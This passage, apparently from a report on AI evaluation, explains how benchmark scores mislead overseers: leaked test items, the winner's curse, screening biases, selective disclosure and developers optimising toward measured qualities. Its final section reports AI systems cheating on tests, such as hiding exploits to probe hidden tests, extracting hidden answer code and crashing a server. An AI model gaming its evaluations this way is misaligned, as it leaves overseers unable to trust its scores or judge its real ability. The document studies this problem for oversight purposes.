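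*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an expert audit of six benchmarks that attributed 63% of the error cases to faults in the benchmarks themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol solved more than 90% of each benchmark's corrected problems in at least one of four attempts. Where experts had changed the reference answer, a memorised copy of the old one would have counted as wrong. Counting the best of four attempts is generous, however, and the system is less reliable on any single attempt.

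A leak also does not always lead to a near-perfect score. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model. The model averaged 53% on six benchmarks after training that included three full repetitions of them, compared with 42% after similar training on clean examples. A model trained on 1.2 million clean examples did better, at 61%. A near-perfect score from a faulty test requires a leak that the system has memorised almost completely, or some other fault that lets nearly everything pass.

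A perfect score is therefore a reason to check the test for a fault, and the result of that check should determine whether the score counts. If the overseer finds that the test items leaked, the score no longer counts in the system's favour, but it doesn't show that the system is weak either.

### How often contamination inflates scores

One way to look for contamination is to reword the items. A system that has the skill should do equally well on both versions, so a lower score on the reworded items suggests that it memorised the originals. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) made this comparison for 47 public models on four benchmarks. Rewording can change an item's difficulty, so they subtracted the gap found in an uncontaminated model.

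They first tried the method on models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. Training on the original test items increased the gap by 19 percentage points on average, and the method flagged 75% of the models trained this way. It flagged neither of the two models given extra training on only the legitimate training data.

The public models ranked in almost the same order on the reworded items as on the originals (rank correlation 0.997), and no model moved more than three places. A second comparison, with newly written items, confirmed an unusual advantage in only 3 of 188 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest advantage was 16 points, for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K.

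Those 3 cases are 1.6% of the total, close to the 2% leak rate in the illustration, but 1.6% is not an estimate of how many tests leak, because the method misses some leaks and can't detect contamination that every model shares. The models are from older families such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, so Xiao and Cheng's conclusion that contamination rarely changes rankings may not hold for systems released since.

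Rewording is also a weak check when a system remembers the answer and not just the wording. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) wrote new coding tasks, each with four possible answers and no clue to which one is right. Singh trained two copies of each model, giving each copy the answers to a different half of the tasks. Both copies face the same tasks, so any difference between them on a given task must come from one having seen its answer.

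Seeing the answers raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and the type of task. The gain was almost the same after rewording. On database tasks, Gemma 4 31B gained 10.7 points with the original wording and 10.3 with the reworded version, so comparing the two would have revealed only 0.4 points of the effect. Singh's tasks are an extreme case, since a system that hasn't seen the answers can only guess. They show that a rewording check can fail badly, but not how much leaks inflate scores on ordinary benchmarks. Xiao and Cheng's rewording check failed too. It flagged none of the models that had trained on the reworded items, although a comparison with newly written items exposed the problem.

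Contamination can change rankings when some systems have seen much more of the test than others. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compares forecasting questions from before and after each model's training cutoff, the date its training data end. Accuracy was up to 26 percentage points higher on the earlier questions, whose outcomes the models may already have known. On uncontaminated questions, the advantage of cloud models over local ones shrank from 35.8% to 8.9%, and the ranking changed substantially. The earlier and later questions may also have differed in difficulty, so contamination might not explain the whole change.

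Some evidence suggests that benchmark material has leaked to recent agents. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, ran two agents on 89 coding tasks and on modified versions with changed requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Without an agent known not to have seen the original tasks, nobody can tell how much of the drop came from the modified tasks being harder. Kimi K3.1 Pro also appeared to state rules from the hidden tests of Terminal-Bench 4.0 that were not in its instructions on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with one for its predecessor. When asked to repeat its instructions for a task about harmonising a melody, it listed the vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. Music textbooks give standard vocal ranges, so a good guess could explain part of that match.

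Qin and colleagues found much stronger evidence in base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, although none of this was in the prompt. One reproduced a spelling mistake ("examble") from HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the model's output matched both the complete question and the reference answer.

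| Base model | HumanEval score | HumanEval items leaked | Average on 20 benchmarks | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 100% | 96% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 98.8% | 74% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 88.7% | 7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 76.4% | 9% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

On HumanEval, the two near-perfect scores belong to the two models that had memorised most of the test, as the hidden failure state model would predict. Four models are too few to establish how often this happens. The other two models have little detectable leakage, and their small losses are partly an artefact. More than a third of each loss comes from WinoGrande, a test built from pairs of nearly identical sentences, where a model can work out one sentence from the other. Qin and colleagues say that these matches are not evidence of leakage, but still count them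 as wrong when calculating the average.

The last column lowers ERNIE's HumanEval score from 100% to 3.7% by marking every leaked item wrong. The lower score is surely far below the model's real ability, because this rule assumes it could not have solved any of those items without the leak. On MATH-500, where the search found no complete leaked items, ERNIE scored 74.6%, the highest of the four. The search can miss leaks, so leaks may have inflated this result too, but the score still gives an overseer some reason to think that ERNIE is a strong model, even though its HumanEval score is uninformative.

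## Selection of winners and of reported results

Even on a test with a sound answer key and no leaks, the top score usually overstates the quality of the system that earned it, because that system came first partly through luck. This is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the problem affects any choice that relies on estimates. Even when every estimate is right on average, the chosen option tends to be worse than its estimate.

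Suppose ten systems each solve 90% of a large pool of tasks, and an evaluator tests each one on its own random sample of 200. The standard error of each score is 2.12 points. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected top score is 90 + 1.54 × 2.12, or about 93.3%. An exact calculation, which accounts for the 100% ceiling, gives 93.1%. On a new sample, the winner's expected score is 90%.

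The top score would be about 1 point too high with two systems and 4 to 5 points too high with fifty. The effect is smaller if all the systems answer the same items, as they do on most benchmarks, because an easy set of items raises all their scores. If the ten systems share half of the variance in their scores, the expected top score drops to about 92.3%.

Near the ceiling, the overstatement is smaller in points but can be more misleading about reliability. If all ten systems solve 99% of tasks, the expected top score is 99.9%, and there is a 76% chance that at least one system solves every task in the test. On average, the winner appears to fail about one task in 800, although its true failure rate is one in 100.

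Selection also makes confidence intervals unreliable. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in A/B tests, the randomised experiments companies use to choose between versions of a product. The launched versions often have inflated estimates and invalid intervals. A 95% interval contains the true success rate 95% of the time for a system chosen in advance, but only about 78% of the time for the top scorer among ten equally good systems.

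The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options with evenly spaced true values. Their original figures contained an error, so the table below uses the corrected ones from Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. The first two columns are in standard deviations of the noise.

| Gap between neighbouring options | Average overstatement of the winner | Chance that the winner is the best option |
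|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original paper gave 0.22 for a gap of 1, which is less than half the correct figure. When a benchmark saturates, the gaps between the top systems shrink relative to the noise, so the winner's score is more inflated and the winner is less likely to be the best system.

### Correcting the winner's score

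Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". When quality and noise are normally distributed, the adjustment is the shrinkage formula given earlier.

Suppose the ten systems still average 90%, but their true success rates have a standard deviation of 2 points. The quality variance is 4 and the noise variance is 4.5, so a score gets a weight of 4/8.5, or 0.47. The expected top score is now 94.5%, and shrinkage reduces it to 92.1%. The winner's true success rate also averages 92.1%, so shrinkage removes the whole bias.

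To make this correction, the overseer has to know the average quality of the field, how much quality varies and how noisy the scores are. The overseer can work out the noise from the number of items, but the other two are harder to find. An overseer who thought the true rates had a standard deviation of 4 points instead of 2 would estimate the winner at 93.5%, still 1.4 points too high. One who thought all the systems were equal would estimate it at 90%, 2.1 points too low.

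An overseer can estimate the quality variance by subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the observed scores. With only ten systems, the estimate would average the true value of 4 but have a standard error of about 4, so it could easily be zero or twice the true value. Results from earlier tests of similar systems would help make the estimate more precise.

The formula does not include the number of competitors, so if the overseer's prior is right, a score of 94.5% leads to the same estimate whether the system beat nine rivals or ninety. But an overseer who estimates the prior from published scores needs the losers' scores as well as the winners'. Suppose ten developers each test ten versions of a system, all with a true success rate of 90%, and publish only the best score. The published scores will average about 93.3%. An overseer who shrinks them towards their average will conclude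 that every system solves about 93.3% of tasks.

### When a higher pass mark admits worse systems

An overseer who wants several acceptable systems may set a pass mark instead of choosing the winner. Lagziel and Lehrer (2019), in *A Bias of Screening*, prove that raising the mark can reduce the average quality of those that pass, as well as their number.

Their example is a journal whose referees grade papers on a 12-point scale. The true grades are C+ for 10% of papers, B− for 40%, B+ for 40% and A− for 10%. Referees give the true grade 80% of the time, and otherwise they are two grades too high or too low with equal probability. If the editor publishes only papers that the referees grade A or higher, 5% of papers are accepted, and four out of five of those are B+ papers that were graded too high. If the editor lowers the bar to A−, 13% are accepted and nine out of thirteen are true A− papers,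 so the journal publishes more papers and their average quality is higher.

As a simpler example, suppose quality is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The score equals quality with probability 0.9, and is 5 points too high or 5 points too low with probability 0.05 each.

| Pass mark | Share of systems that pass | Expected quality of those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.95 |
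| 5 | 5% | 0.50 |
| 6 | 2.5% | 1.00 |

At a pass mark of 1, a good system passes unless its score is 5 points too low, and a bad system passes only if its score is 5 points too high. Half of all systems pass, and 95% of those are good, so the expected quality of a passing system is 0.95. At a pass mark of 5, only systems whose scores are 5 points too high pass. Good and bad systems are equally likely to have that error, so passing gives no information about quality.

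A mark of 6 excludes every bad system, but only because the large error is always exactly 5. If the error varied by a point or two, some bad systems would also reach 6.

A benchmark score can't be 5 times the full range of quality, but a leak can have the same effect. In the earlier illustration, capable systems solve 95% of 100 items and weak ones solve 80%, but in the 2% of cases where the items leak, any system solves 99%.

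| Pass mark | Share of systems that pass | Chance that a passing system is capable |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | 57% | 87% |
| 92 | 48% | 98% |
| 95 | 32% | 97% |
| 98 | 8% | 88% |
| 100 | 1% | 64% |

The best pass mark here is 92. Adding the upper limit of 97 suggested earlier improves the selection further, because 40% of all systems then pass, and 99.7% of those are capable. Lagziel and Lehrer similarly argue that the journal's editor would do better to accept papers graded A− or A+ and reject those graded A.

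### What kind of noise this requires

A higher pass mark can reduce expected quality only if the monotone likelihood ratio property fails, so neither normally distributed noise nor ordinary luck in the choice of items can cause this. But Lagziel and Lehrer prove that whenever quality varies within a limited range, some noise distribution will cause it, even if the noise must be symmetric and independent of quality. In extreme cases, the lower mark selects almost perfectly while the higher one does no better than accepting everyone.

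The noise can be small on average, as in one of their proofs, where errors are nearly always tiny and occasionally large. High accuracy makes the reversal sharper, because the higher mark excludes the many accurate scores just below it. They also show that raising the mark can't reduce expected quality as long as the mark stays below average quality minus the largest possible error, so the risk comes from strict marks. The loss can't exceed the distance between the largest positive and negative errors.

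Heinsalu (2019), in *Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity imply a bias of screening*, strengthens the result by showing that a single kind of noise can cause a reversal for every distribution of quality over a given range. The systems that pass the lower mark can also be more likely to exceed any given level of quality, not just better on average. Heinsalu gives conditions that rule out this stronger reversal between two individual scores. One is that quality can take any value in an interval and the errors span a range no wider than that interval. Even then, the average quality of systems above a pass mark can fall as the mark rises.

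*Screening Dominance* (Lagziel and Lehrer, 2022) shows that extra noise can sometimes help if the pass mark is fixed. In the example with scores of 0 and 1, suppose the mark must stay at 5 and the overseer adds or subtracts 1 point on a coin toss. The good systems with the large positive error still pass, but half of the bad systems with that error now fail, so the expected quality of the systems that pass rises from 0.50 to 0.67. An overseer who could choose the mark would do much better by lowering it to 1.

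### Repeated selection

Overseers often select more than once. A buyer may drop the weakest suppliers each year, and a developer may discard the weaker versions of a model at each stage of training. In Denrell and colleagues' simulations with persistent, long-tailed luck, firms that survive 100 rounds of selection are less likely to be skilled than firms that survive 20.

Denrell and colleagues explain the decline by what a firm must do to survive. If luck changes every round, a firm that survives 20 rounds has passed 20 separate tests, none of which required an extreme performance. If luck persists, the firm has in effect passed the same test 20 times against ever stronger competitors, which does require an extreme performance. As the earlier comparison of normal and long-tailed luck showed, an extreme performance is weak evidence of skill only if luck is long-tailed. With normal luck, the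 share of skilled firms keeps rising even when luck persists. The decline can also occur when luck accumulates from round to round instead of staying constant, if each round removes enough firms.

The leak example is similar. Suppose a system must score at least 95 in every round, each round uses 100 new items from the same source, and a leak exposes either the whole source or none of it. A system that passes one round has a 97% probability of being capable. That probability falls to 84% for a system that passes five rounds and 58% for one that passes ten. A capable system without a leak passes each round only 62% of the time, so most systems that pass all ten rounds have seen the items. If each round instead used a different source, with its own 2% chance of a leak, passing two rounds would raise the probability to 99.9%.

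The winner's curse occurs whenever luck affects which system comes first, even if the noise in the scores is ordinary. The reversals occur only when the noise makes an extreme score a sign of error, and the decline over repeated rounds also requires that error to persist. An overseer with no reason to suspect such noise can treat a higher pass mark as stricter, but should still adjust the winner's score downward.

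### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

In these examples, the overseer sees every score and makes the selection. Developers can also make a selection before the overseer sees any scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied this on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users ask a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The leaderboard turns these votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one model beats another depends on the difference between their ratings.

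Some developers privately tested several versions of a model on the leaderboard and published only one. Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues found 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, 10 from Google, one from the start-up Reka, and none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 variants on the separate leaderboard for image tasks, bringing its total to 43.

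The paper estimates the benefit by simulating a developer who tests many variants and keeps the best. Its figures are inconsistent. The summary reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while the main text reports about 50 points from 20.

The researchers also tested this on the real leaderboard by submitting the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. The two entries received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

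Arena, the organisation that runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this. It pointed out that the simulated gain depends on how much the variants' ratings differ, which Singh and colleagues had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. It also said that the two ratings of the same model had overlapping confidence intervals, that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use it. Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which develops the Aya models and competes with the companies criticised in the paper, and Arena is defending its own product.

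Much of the disagreement about the size of the gain comes from different assumptions about how widely the variants' ratings are spread. If the ratings are normally distributed, a gain of 11 points from 50 variants implies a standard deviation of about 5, a gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies about 27, and a gain of 100 points from 10 variants implies about 65. In the simulation, the variants also differ in real quality, so part of the larger gains would be real improvement. Arena argues that helping developers find their best model is good, and it is right about that part of the gains.

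In one Aya experiment, two ratings of the identical model differed by 17 points, about 1.1 standard errors, so Arena is right that this is ordinary noise. But with intervals this wide, a developer who keeps the higher of two ratings gains about 6 points on average without any improvement in the model. In the other experiment, two versions of the larger model differed by 38 points, about 2.2 standard errors, so one is probably better, although the leaderboard is likely to exaggerate the difference.

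New votes reduce the bias, but more slowly than Arena's reply might suggest. Arena said it would mark a published model's rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive if the developer had tested more than 10 variants at once. If the model was chosen after 2,000 votes and those votes still count, half of the original bias remains when Arena removes the mark. A benchmark with fixed items gets no new evidence of this kind. Running the winner again on the same items averages out the randomness in its answers, but not any luck in how well those items suited it.

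Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, objected that Arena's first, shorter reply ignored the most important point, that the rejected variants' scores stay hidden. Arena's longer reply defended its policy of publishing results only for publicly available models. Singh and colleagues want every score published, including those of private variants, and a limit on how many variants a developer can test at once, such as three. Publishing the scores would help an overseer more than the limit would, because the scores would show how much a developer's variants differ and so how far to adjust the best one's score downward.

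The organisers of a leaderboard also decide which results remain visible. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena had, without announcing it, almost stopped showing users 205 of its 243 public models. The official list of retired models had only 47 entries. Of the 205, 64% were open-weight or open-source. A model that is no longer compared with new models keeps a rating based on older opponents, which makes its rank less reliable. Arena promised to mark retired models clearly.

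### When silence is bad news

An overseer who cannot force developers to publish may still learn from the results they withhold. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that buyers should treat a seller's silence as a sign of low quality. Suppose five developers have verified scores of 60, 70, 80, 90 and 95, and buyers know that each developer has a score. If nobody publishes, buyers expect the average, 79, so the developers with 80, 90 and 95 gain by publishing. Buyers then expect 65 from a silent developer, so the one with 70 publishes too. Only the developer with 60 gains nothing by publishing, and if it stays silent, buyers can infer its score.

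The argument holds only if developers can't lie about their scores, publishing costs nothing, and buyers know that a developer that publishes no score is withholding one. Saturation undermines the last condition, because a developer may have skipped a saturated benchmark on the grounds that its score wouldn't distinguish its system from the others.

Suppose half of all systems would do well on a benchmark and half badly, and developers never publish bad results. If developers with good systems skip the benchmark 10% of the time for innocent reasons, a system with no published result has a 9% chance of being good (0.1/1.1). If they skip it 90% of the time, the chance is 47% (0.9/1.9), close to the 50% for all systems. A missing result is then almost uninformative, because overseers can hardly distinguish developers who withheld a bad result from those who stopped using the benchmark.

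Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, found a clear case in which missing scores were not a sign of weakness. The Indian model Sarvam-105B has reported scores of 90.6% on MMLU and 98.6% on MATH-500. The four leading models in their comparison, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, have no reported score on either test. Yet Sarvam-105B scores 78.7% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 94.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 11.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, compared with 64.7% for Claude Opus 5. An overseer who treated the missing scores as evidence of weakness would wrongly conclude that Sarvam-105B was stronger.

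A missing result on a harder test is more difficult to interpret. No Indian model in the study reports a result on ARC-AGI-2 or ARC-AGI-3, and 10 of the 12 organisations that the Indian government supports have published no standard results in the areas the study covers. Agarwal and Jain point out that a missing result can mean that nobody ran the test, that the developer kept the result private or left the test out for strategic reasons, or that the test did not apply, but public records do not show which explanation is correct.

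Competition can also make developers prefer silence when they commit to a policy before they know their results. *The Price of Competitive Information Disclosure* (Banerjee, Munagala and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that can be illustrated with ten developers. Each has a 10% chance of a good system, and a buyer will choose one. If all ten commit to publishing, each is chosen 10% of the time. If one commits to silence instead, the buyer will choose it whenever the other nine all turn out to be bad, which happens 39% of the time. Universal disclosure is therefore unstable. Grossman and Milgrom's argument, which seems to favour universal disclosure, applies to developers who know their results before deciding whether to publish.

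The buyer may not lose much when developers choose their own policies. In this example, if there are many developers and each wants only to be chosen, full information would raise the quality the buyer gets by about 26%.

### Two results for GPT-6 Astra

A developer can also choose which of several true results to report for the same system. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. The higher score came from a set-up with OpenAI's own context management, the software that controls what information a model has available during a long session. Depending on which score they saw, readers would think either that Astra had reached the benchmark's ceiling or that it had more than a third of the scale left.

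Unlike the gain from choosing a lucky variant, a gap of 37 points between two set-ups is far too large to put down to noise. Neither shrinkage nor repeated testing would bring the scores together, because they measure different things. An overseer comparing models should give them the same set-up, so the figure to compare with Claude Opus 5's 30.2% is 62.7%. The lead is then 32.5 points instead of almost 70.

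Publishing both scores lets an overseer choose the one that fits the question. If a developer had published only the best result from several set-ups, the score could still be accurate for the set-up that produced it, but outsiders would not know how much of it depended on the software around the model.

### Model cards that cannot be compared

Developers usually publish test results in a model card, a document that accompanies a new model. The natural way to measure progress is to compare a model's card with its predecessor's, but the results often aren't comparable. Dong and colleagues examined 57 cards for flagship models that seven laboratories released between 2024 and 2026. They counted results as comparable only if the benchmark, version, subset of tasks and harness were the same. Only a third of a card's results on agent benchmarks were comparable with those of the laboratory's previous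 flagship.

Dong and colleagues use this figure only to motivate their study and don't explain how they classified the results, so it is a rough guide. They also don't claim that laboratories change benchmarks to hide poor results. Laboratories can also drop a test because it is contaminated or saturated. The last flagship card to report SWE-bench Verified appeared in April 2026, when the benchmark could no longer rank the top agents.

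Changing a test leaves an overseer with less evidence, even when there are good reasons for the change. If a new model scores 60% on a benchmark that its predecessor never took, the score doesn't show whether the new model is better. The comparable third may also give a biased picture of progress, since the laboratory chooses which tests to keep and may favor those on which the new model gained most. A laboratory that moves to a harder benchmark can avoid this problem by running its previous flagship on the new test, with the same harness, and publishing both scores.

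## Developers and systems that respond to the test

Developers choose what to work on as well as which results to publish. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled an agent who has several tasks and a principal who can measure only some of them. If the agent's reward depends on the measured tasks, the agent shifts effort to them from the others. This can happen without any cheating, even when the measured work is useful and the score is accurate.

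### How a score can reach 100 while quality falls

Suppose a developer has 100 units of effort to divide between two qualities of a coding system: whether its code works and whether people can maintain that code. The only benchmark measures the first quality, on a scale that stops at 100. Each quality equals 10 times the square root of the effort spent on it, and the overseer values the two equally.

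At first the developer also values a point of benchmark score and a point of maintainability equally, and splits its effort evenly between them. Then the benchmark starts to affect sales, and a point of score becomes worth twice as much to the developer as a point of maintainability. If each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the best split is proportional to the squares of these values, or 4 to 1 in favor of the score.

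| Situation | Total effort | Effort on working code | Effort on maintainability | Score | Maintainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score has no special importance | 100 | 50 | 50 | 71 | 71 |
| Score affects sales | 100 | 80 | 20 | 89 | 45 |
| Score affects sales, 25% more effort | 125 | 100 | 25 | 100 | 50 |
| Score affects sales, 50% more effort | 150 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 71 |

With 125 units of effort, the system has a perfect score, but its code is harder to maintain than when the score was 71. With 150 units, maintainability has only returned to its starting level. An overseer who sees only the score can't tell these two cases apart.

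When the score began to affect sales, total quality fell from 141 to 134, although total effort didn't change. An overseer who can't measure maintainability may therefore do better to give the score less weight. The ceiling limits the damage, because once the score reaches 100, more effort on working code can't raise it and the developer goes back to maintainability. In practice, the developer may move on to the next benchmark instead.

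### Weighting items by what they encourage

Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, use the multitask model to work out how much each item in a benchmark should count. The benchmark's designer chooses the weights, and a developer then decides where to spend effort. For a single item, the best weight is

weight = value × improvability / (improvability + risk aversion × noise)

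Value is how much society gains from better performance on the item. Improvability is how strongly performance responds to effort, given what the effort costs. Noise is the variance in results from the same effort, caused by things like luck in a training run. If value and risk aversion are both 1, an item with an improvability of 4 and a noise of 1 gets a weight of 0.8. With an improvability of 1 and a noise of 4, the weight is 0.2.

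The fraction has the same form as the shrinkage weight, but for a different reason. A noisy item counts for less here because a cautious developer avoids work that may not show up in the score.

This formula would not solve the maintainability problem, because it assumes that society values only performance on the items, and reweighting cannot help with a quality that no item measures. The basic model also has no ceiling. An appendix allows for diminishing returns, which would give a saturated item almost no weight because performance on it can hardly improve. That makes sense for encouraging progress, but it would also give developers less reason to keep solving the item.

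Haupt and colleagues estimated the three ingredients for OLMES, a collection of older question sets that includes MMLU and HellaSwag.

| Ingredient | Source of the estimate | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 1,500 workers' views on where they want AI | Only 6% of the items' links to work activities, weighted by strength, are to activities where workers welcome AI both as a replacement and as an assistant |
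| Improvability | Versions of a 4-billion-parameter model with different training | Training on example answers is the cheapest way to improve 50% of items, reinforcement learning 35% and more pretraining 14% |
| Noise | Eight training runs of a 410-million-parameter model | HellaSwag is about three times as noisy as MMLU after allowing for difficulty |

By the workers' standards, every mathematics item was worse than at least one general-knowledge item. This result depends on whose views are counted, and Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out consumers, students and scientific users, as well as safety.

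The estimates for individual items are very uncertain. One HellaSwag item, about tricks with trained dogs, ranks 1,489th for improvability, with a 95% interval from 194th to 13,373rd. The models are also far smaller than the leading systems. The study excluded items that these models nearly always passed or nearly always failed, so it provides no direct evidence about saturated items. The researchers also did not combine the three estimates into a set of weights, so the formula remains untested.

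The study argues that equal weights push developers towards items that are easy to improve, and that better weights would reduce this distortion, but this conclusion doesn't follow from the formula. If two items are equally valuable and equally noisy, the formula gives more weight to the one that is easier to improve. Working on items that are easy to improve is wasteful only if they are less valuable, which the study does not show.

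### Wang and Huang's five axioms

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to the AI system instead of its developer. They claim that any optimised system will put too little effort into qualities that its evaluation does not cover. Their five axioms are:

1. Quality has at least two dimensions.
2. The evaluation has fewer dimensions than quality does.
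3. The system's effort responds to the evaluation.
4. Effort is limited.
5. As a system gets more tools, the dimensions of quality grow with the number of pairs of tools.

The main result needs only the first four, plus the assumption that the system acts as if it were maximising a weighted sum of the dimensions of quality. If w is a dimension's value to the overseer and r is its weight in the evaluation, the system gives an unmeasured dimension weight (1 − λ)w and a measured one weight λr + (1 − λ)w. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation drives behaviour rather than the overseer's wishes. Unmeasured dimensions lose the largest share of their weight, and because total effort is fixed, effort shifts from them to the measured ones.

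The proof does not establish how large the loss is. In the coding example, with 100 units of effort and r and w both equal to 1, the loss ranges from trivial to serious.

| λ | Score | Maintainability | Loss of total quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 74 | 67 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 89 | 45 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 99.5 | 10 | 23% |

The second axiom is meant to cover every realistic evaluation, but the proof covers only those that ignore some dimension entirely. A single score need not make a system neglect a quality, provided graders notice that quality. If an expert gave each program one mark that reflected both qualities equally, the system would gain nothing by neglecting either. Wang and Huang consider a similar objection and reply that a single score lets a system optimise in only one direction, but that does no harm if it is the direction the overseer wants.

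The proof also assumes that effort on one dimension does not improve the others. Wang and Huang write that overlap would weaken the effect but not remove it, as long as some unmeasured dimension is imperfectly correlated with all the measured ones. The coding example can be an exception. If each unit of effort on working code helped maintainability half as much as a unit spent directly on maintainability, the overseer would want all 100 units spent on working code, which is also what the system would choose.

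Wang and Huang propose an index for predicting which qualities a system will neglect. The index is a dimension's weight in the system's behaviour divided by its value to the overseer. A measured dimension that scores below 1 is supposed to get too little effort, but this can be wrong because effort taken from unmeasured work can move to that dimension. If λ is 0.5 and the evaluation's weight on working code is 0.8, the index for working code is 0.9, yet working code gets 76 units of effort instead of the ideal 50. The index is safer for comparing dimensions than for judging one alone.

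The fifth axiom supports a separate claim, that evaluations cover a shrinking share of quality as systems get more tools. If every tool and every pair of tools needs a check, 10 tools need 55 checks and 100 tools need 5,050. An evaluator who can run five checks per tool would cover 91% of the checks for 10 tools and 10% for 100. But if each tool interacts with only a few others, the number of checks grows in proportion to the number of tools, and coverage need not fall. The axiom excludes this case by assuming that a fixed share of pairs interact. Wang and Huang report no experiments, but they suggest giving the same model more tools and measuring qualities that its evaluation ignores.

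### When a more precise test makes the overseer worse off

Better measurement can backfire even for a quality that the test does reflect. *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (Si and Zhou, 2026) studies an overseer who approves or rejects candidates using a noisy score. Candidates know their own quality and can spend resources to raise their scores. Better candidates need fewer resources for each point, but spending them doesn't improve anyone's quality. Without a test, the overseer would reject everyone.

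If the test is noisy, a weak candidate has little reason to prepare, since it might fail anyway. A more precise test makes preparation more likely to work, so more weak candidates prepare and pass. Precision also prevents some accidental passes and failures. Once the test is precise, few of these errors are left to prevent, and the harm from passing more weak candidates is larger than the benefit of preventing them.

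In one of Si and Zhou's illustrations, quality is spread evenly between 5 and 15, and the value to the overseer of approving a candidate is the candidate's quality minus 11. With exponentially distributed noise, their equations give the following results.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Lowest quality that prepares | Overseer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4 | 11.0 | 0.43 |
| 3.8 | 10.0 | 0.46 |
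| 3.0 | 9.0 | 0.44 |
| 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.33 |
| Almost 0 | 7.8 | 0.28 |

An overseer who could see quality directly would get 0.80. With an almost noiseless test, about 45% of the approved candidates have quality below 11, so the overseer would have been better off rejecting them.

The problem disappears if the overseer commits to a pass mark in advance. With almost no noise and a fixed mark of 11, preparation is not worthwhile for candidates below 11, and the payoff approaches 0.80. But the commitment is hard to keep. If only good candidates prepare, a score slightly below the mark probably also comes from a good candidate, and the overseer will want to accept it. Candidates who expect this leniency will prepare even if they are weak.

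The result could apply to a regulator or buyer who approves systems one at a time, adjusts the standard after seeing scores, and uses a benchmark that developers can prepare for without improving their systems. It does not apply to a buyer who picks the higher-scoring of two systems, because Si and Zhou show that competition for a single place removes the problem. The problem also need not arise when a developer's reward rises steadily with the score instead of depending on a pass. If preparation improves the system, as practice on varied problems might, the extra effort is partly useful and the model overstates the harm.

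The result doesn't justify continuing to use a saturated benchmark. Noise discourages preparation because a well-prepared system can still fail, but at a ceiling every well-prepared system gets about the same high score. Preparation therefore works reliably, and the overseer can't tell which systems needed it to score well.

### Systems that cheat during the test

A system can also raise its own score by cheating during the test. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, warns that this may become a larger problem if more capable models are better at finding new ways to cheat. NIST distinguishes two kinds of cheating. In the first, a model finds the solution somewhere it shouldn't, as when models looked up walkthroughs for hacking challenges online. In the second, a model takes advantage of a gap in the scoring, as when models crashed a server instead of exploiting the intended weakness. Agents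 have more opportunities to cheat than systems that only answer questions, because they can often run code or use the internet.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, could not reliably measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon because it found so much cheating. A 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes half the time. METR's definition of cheating includes exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

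| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

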